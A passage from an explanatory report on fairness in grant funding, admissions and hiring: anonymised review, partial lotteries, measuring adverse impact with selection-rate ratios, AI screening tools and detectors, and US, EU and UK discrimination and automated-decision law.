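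Something other than anonymity could have narrowed the gap in the trial, because New Horizons also asked for riskier ideas and had a simpler form. Age had no consistent effect on success, which is mildly reassuring for younger researchers. UKRI didn't report results by first language or university, although less well-known applicants should gain most from hiding names.

Both rounds also came before ChatGPT. Without names, reviewers have only the text to judge, and AI has made the text less informative. A proposal still gives them a plan to assess, so anonymity makes more sense for proposals than for cover letters. Non-native writers could do particularly well, since AI can now correct their English and reviewers can't see a foreign name. But a short outline may not contain enough detail to separate a good idea from a merely plausible one. A funder could hide names while reviewers score the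 idea, then check the track record only to see whether the team can do the work.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and the funder picks some of them at random. Reviewers agree so little that the order of proposals near the cut-off is largely chance, and a draw saves the time they would spend arguing over that order.

NERC, UKRI's environmental research council, introduced a partial lottery in 2023. It funded the best proposals outright and drew lots among those just below. Over four rounds it received 606 applications and made 112 awards. UKRI's *NERC ‘Pushing the Frontiers’* (2025) reports the results and estimates what would have happened with a typical draw.

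| Lead in award rate, in percentage points | With a typical draw | With the actual draw |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants over others | 12 | 9 |
| Applicants without a declared disability over those with one | 8 | 7 |
| Men over women | 4 | 2 |

White applicants had led by about 16 points under the schemes that the lottery replaced. Some of the improvement was luck in the draw. NERC also changed other things at the same time, and all of the improvement could be chance, because only about 60 applicants came from ethnic minorities.

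Even a lottery among all the fundable proposals would have left much of the gap in place, because reviewers had already scored a larger share of minority applicants' proposals as not good enough to fund.

The new scheme also ended a separate route for new investigators, which UKRI thinks is probably why applicants in their thirties fell from 30% of the total to 24%. Their share of awards stayed at about a quarter. This suggests that a lottery does little harm to younger researchers who apply, but that a funder should keep any reserved route it already has.

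The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has run a larger trial of partial randomisation since 2022 for its grants of up to £10,000. The share of awards going to Asian and British Asian researchers rose from 11% to 17%, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The share going to Black and Black British researchers rose from 2% to 3%.

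Much of the rise in Asian and British Asian researchers' share of awards came from the rise in their share of applications, from 13% to 19%. If they had been as successful relative to other applicants as before, their share of awards would have reached about 16% without the lottery. Interim figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) suggest the lottery played a larger role. Non-white researchers went from 25% to 35% of applicants and from 19% to 34% of winners. By the same calculation, the change in applicants explains only about half of the rise in their share of winners.

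The British Academy's trial of partial randomisation for small grants began within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so AI could explain some of the new applications. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) therefore compared the scheme with the academy's fellowships, which had no lottery but whose applicants could also use ChatGPT. They still found about 500 extra applicants a year, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The lottery probably attracted many of the extra applicants, although AI might have encouraged people to apply for small grants more than for fellowships.

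Less well-known universities gained only a little. The share of awards going to researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, including those with no institution, rose from 85% to 87%. The academy's reports give no results by sex or first language. The only evidence on career stage is the chief executive's impression that junior researchers prefer the lottery, because they can tell their department that they passed the quality test and were unlucky in the draw. If being able to say this keeps applicants who narrowly miss out from giving up, the lottery could weaken the Matthew effect.

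A lottery can increase reviewers' workload. The British Academy now gets about 70% more applications than before its lottery, and reviewers still have to check that each one is good enough. If the number of awards stays the same, each applicant's chance falls by about 40%. Extra polish makes no difference once a proposal has passed the quality check, so applicants have less reason to spend weeks on it. But a second application gives them a second chance in the draw, and an LLM can write one in minutes. A funder that uses a lottery should therefore allow only one entry per person.

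### Drawing lots before anyone reads the proposals

A German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, avoids the extra reviewing by holding the lottery first. Applicants submit an outline of up to 1,500 characters. The foundation checks their eligibility and draws 500 applicants, who then write full proposals for peer review. The number of women applying rose by 10% and the number of funded projects by women rose by 23%, according to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’* (2025). The estimated cost to applicants, reviewers and staff was 68% lower than with a conventional process.

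This comparison covers the same funding line before and after the change, so other factors could have contributed to the increase. There are no figures on early-career applicants or non-native English speakers. Both groups should benefit from the first-stage draw, where neither a good CV nor good English improves the odds, but applicants who are drawn still face ordinary peer review.

Polishing the outline with AI doesn't help an applicant either. But the draw is as likely to reject an excellent idea as a poor one. If 5,000 people apply, nobody will read a full proposal from 4,500 of them. Finn Luebber, one of the researchers who studied the scheme, replies that there is hardly any evidence that peer review is better at finding the best ideas. Yusuf's figures support that doubt, but reviewers who agree with each other a little still choose better than a draw does, so a funder with enough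 reviewers should have them read the proposals before any draw.

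## Measuring who gained and who lost in a selection round

Selectors can find out who gained and who lost by counting how many people from each group pass each stage and comparing the counts with earlier rounds. Deciding which counts to combine is harder. Telling whether the response to AI caused a change is harder still, because admissions and hiring have changed in several other ways since 2022.

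### What to record

For each applicant, the selector should record how they came in (open application, referral or a recruiter's approach), which stages they reached, and whether they were rejected or withdrew. Readers should also score each part of the file separately before they discuss it. Otherwise nobody can work out later what the decision would have been without the essay.

Under US guidelines, employers should keep these records by sex and race. To measure the effects of discounting text, a selector also needs to know applicants' first language, family income or parents' education, and career stage. The people making decisions shouldn't see these answers.

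Withdrawals need to be counted separately. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination, leaves people who withdraw voluntarily out of its calculation, according to its *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*. But if most people who drop out at a recorded interview come from one group, that stage has changed the shortlist even though the employer rejected nobody.

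If software scores the applications, the selector should check that it gives the same file the same score. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two recruitment platforms by sending identical CVs to identical job listings, and the scores differed. On one platform, the differences were large enough to decide who got an interview. Both platforms also scored generic ChatGPT-written CVs above human-written ones, although the ChatGPT CVs didn't name the candidate's employers or universities. An applicant who uses AI could therefore gain when software scores the file and lose when a suspicious person reads it, and only separate records for each stage would show this.

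### A worked example

A group's selection-rate ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a programme has 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, and invites 192 people to interview. The next year it has the same number of applicants from each group and the same number of interviews, but trusts written applications less, so it gives 96 of the interviews to referred applicants. It gives the other 96 to the remaining applicants, selecting from both groups at the same rate.

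| | Group A interviewed | Group B interviewed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 120 of 600 (20%) | 72 of 400 (18%) | 0.90 |
| Second year, referred | 80 of 80 | 16 of 16 | 1.00 |
| Second year, everyone else | about 55 of 520 (10.6%) | about 41 of 384 (10.6%) | 1.00 |
| Second year, total | about 135 of 600 (22.5%) | about 57 of 400 (14.2%) | 0.63 |

Group B lost about 15 interviews, though the programme treated everyone the same within each stage. The whole gap comes from group A having five times as many referrals, which can easily happen because people tend to refer others like themselves.

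An auditor who checked each route separately would find two perfect ratios and miss the problem. Under the EEOC's explanatory notes, employers avoid this by counting all the routes into a job together. An employer normally needs to examine each part of the process only if the combined figures show a gap.

If the two groups had equal chances, a gap as large as the second year's would arise about once in a thousand rounds. The change from the first year is less certain, because the first year's ratio was also partly luck. A difference that large between the years would arise about 7% of the time even if nothing had changed. The records resolve this uncertainty here because they show exactly how many interviews went to referrals.

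### The four-fifths guideline

Since 1978, American agencies have generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower rate of selection. They use this rule of thumb to decide which gaps to look into. The programme passes in the first year, when the ratio of the two rates is 0.90, and fails in the second, when it is 0.63. Neither result settles whether the programme discriminated unlawfully.

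The four-fifths rule works badly with small numbers. The EEOC's notes give the example of an employer who hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67, but four hires are too few to conclude anything. In another example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black hiring rate would have been higher than the white rate.

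*Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) found in simulations that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the groups didn't really differ. The same can happen when interviewees are drawn by lot. If a programme drew 20 interviewees from 60 applicants in group A and 40 in group B, group B's selection rate would be less than four-fifths of group A's about 22% of the time, and the reverse would happen about as often. With ten times as many applicants and interviews, the figure for each group would be about 5%.

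A significance test avoids most of these false alarms but misses real gaps. With groups of only 60 and 40 applicants, it would detect a gap as large as the one in the worked example about one time in six. A small department should therefore combine the results of several rounds run under the same rules, which the guideline in EEOC (2024) allows.

The ratio can also hide a problem when nearly everyone passes a stage. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged 3% of honest non-native writers and 1% of honest native ones. The ratio of their pass rates is 0.98, which looks excellent, even though the non-native writers were three times as likely to be flagged. Selectors should compare rejection rates as well as pass rates at such stages.

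### Why pooled figures mislead

It is right to combine results across the routes into one job, but combining them across different jobs can hide unfairness. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that all used screening software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and for each position, a model recommended some of them based on how they played.

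Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions with enough data. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 15% of applications.

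Pooling selection rates across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Suppose the tool recommends 50% of white and 65% of Black applicants for the warehouse job, and 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants for the finance job. If each group splits evenly between the two jobs, the pooled rates are 55% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.95. The ratio for the finance job alone is 0.67.

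Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will find some bad ratios by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore required a gap to be statistically significant and then applied a stricter standard to allow for the number of tests. Without the stricter standard, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. About 60% of all applicants hadn't stated theirs, so the study probably missed some gaps.

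The study covers games from 2018 to 2022, not written applications, and it doesn't measure who would have done the job well. Its lesson about counting still applies to a university that selects separately for each course. It should calculate a ratio for each course, because the overall figure could look good even if the economics department had become less open, as long as the history department had become more open.

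Some harm doesn't show up in any single selector's records. Among people who applied to ten positions, the screening software rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Similarly, if many universities buy the same AI-text detector, it may flag an honest applicant at all of them because of their writing style, but each university would see only its own decision.

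### Re-scoring old applications

A selector can test a rule change on a past round before adopting it. It ranks that round's applicants again without the written part, fills the same number of places, and counts the applicants who would have gained or lost a place. Because the applicants are the same in both rankings, any difference must come from the rule change.

The remaining scores must not depend on the essay. A reader who loved an essay may also have scored the applicant's activities generously, so someone who hasn't seen the essay should rescore a sample of the files. The exercise also can't show how applicants will respond to a new rule, for instance by looking for more referrals.

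After the change, the selector can apply both rules to both rounds. The ratios in this example are invented.

| | Last round's applicants | This round's applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule, with the essay | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| New rule, without the essay | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.68. With the rule unchanged, it would have fallen to 0.82, because the applicants and their essays had changed. The new rule, which dropped the essay, lowered it by another 0.14. Someone who compared only the two actual results would attribute the whole fall to the new rule.

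### Separating the response to AI from other changes

In June 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled that universities may not consider an applicant's race as such, though they may consider what the applicant writes about how race has affected them. The 2023–24 admissions round was the first under that ruling. Duke also stopped rating essays and test scores in that round, so a change in the racial mix of its students that year could have at least three causes.

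Comparing Duke with similar colleges that kept rating essays would help separate the effect of discounting essays from the effect of the ruling, which applied to all of them. The comparison needs data from several earlier rounds to show that the colleges had been moving in parallel, which the groups at Lee and colleagues' engineering school had not. It could also examine income and first language, which the ruling didn't directly concern. But the two effects can't be fully separated for race. The ruling left the essay as one of the few places where a college can learn how race has shaped someone's life, so a college that discounts essays also gives less weight to that information.

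The effects of a change in test policy are easier to measure if the scores are in the files. The selector can re-rank the applicants with and without the test, and with and without the essay, to see how much each change affects the ranking. If the college stopped collecting scores, it can't do this for the applicants who never sent one.

A weak job market can lower the ratio of group B's interview rate to group A's even when the employer changes nothing. Stanford HAI reports that companies now get nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. If group B's scores average 0.2 standard deviations below group A's and the employer interviews 20% of group A, about 15% of group B will get an interview, a ratio of 0.74. If three times as many people apply for the same number of interviews, the employer can interview only about 7% of group A, and the ratio falls to 0.67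 because a small difference in averages matters more near the top of a ranking. To remove this effect, the employer can apply this year's selection rate to last year's ranking before comparing the two years.

The best method is to have two panels score the same applications, one with the written part and one without, and use only one panel's scores to make the selection. Unlike a comparison between years, this keeps the applicants, the economy and the law the same, so any difference beyond ordinary disagreement between panels comes from the text. A few hundred files would be enough to show a large effect. An organisation with many similar vacancies could instead choose at random which ones drop the cover letter.

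### Following up on the people selected

Selection rates show who got in, but not whether the selector chose the right people. A year later, the selector should compare how people from each group and each route are doing, looking mainly at those who only just got in. If those from group B do clearly better than those from group A, group B probably had to meet a higher standard.

This still leaves out everyone who was rejected. A programme with 192 interviews could set aside 20 for applicants drawn at random from those the new rule would screen out. If these applicants do as well at interview as the weakest of those invited as usual, the rule is rejecting people it should keep. Twenty interviews won't prove much, but the programme could combine the results of several rounds. The interviewers shouldn't know which applicants were drawn at random.

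### The law in the United States

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers most employers with at least 15 staff, a hiring rule that is neutral in form can be unlawful if it disadvantages people of one race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The applicant must first show that a particular practice caused the disadvantage. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that would have disadvantaged the group less.

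Title VII hasn't changed, but the federal government now reads it much more narrowly. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, argues that the law should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It also presumes that aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related, so an employer that replaces cover letters with tests faces little risk of federal enforcement. Former agency leaders reply that the opinion relies on a Supreme Court justice's concurrence that no other justice joined, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

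The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and rejected applicants can still sue. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for this reason. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to finish withdrawing the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The four-fifths calculation will remain useful for comparing selection rates even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

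Employers must also be careful how they act on an audit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It is safer to test a method on old data, choose it because it predicts performance, and set the rules before the round begins. An employer that finds a large racial gap should get legal advice before changing anything.

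Applicants to universities have less protection. Title VI prohibits intentional discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, but since 2001 private individuals haven't been able to sue under it over disparate impact alone. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025.

No federal statute deals specifically with automated hiring. New York City requires an independent bias audit of some hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues note that employers have discretion over whether the law applies to them, and that the city's guidance seems to let auditors pool data from different employers. Illinois and California explicitly apply their discrimination laws to AI used in hiring.

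### The law in the European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law calls the same idea indirect discrimination. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts people of a particular ethnic origin, sex, religion, age, disability or sexual orientation at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. This applies to employment and, for ethnic origin, also to education. The UK's Equality Act 2010 applies a similar test to employers and universities. British public bodies, including most universities and UKRI, must also consider how their policies affect equality. Neither system has a four-fifths threshold or requires the applicant to prove intent.

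None of these laws directly bans discrimination based on poverty or first language. A non-native writer would usually have to argue that a rule disadvantages people of their ethnic or national origin. A low-income applicant may have no claim, so a selector that wants to protect poorer applicants can't rely on legal compliance to do so.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, generally gives people a right not to face a significant decision made solely by software. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but applicants must then be able to ask for a human review and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, an AI detector's score could count if a recruiter rejects nearly everyone the detector flags.

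The EU's AI Act also classes systems that filter job applications or decide university admission as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Bommasani and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, possibly until December 2027, so selectors should check which date now applies.

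The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of the rule on automated decisions. An organisation can now make most significant decisions by software alone if it tells the people affected, lets them respond and offers a human review. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, remain more restricted. A decision counts as automated unless a person is meaningfully involved, and a recruiter who approves the software's rejections without opening the files probably isn't.
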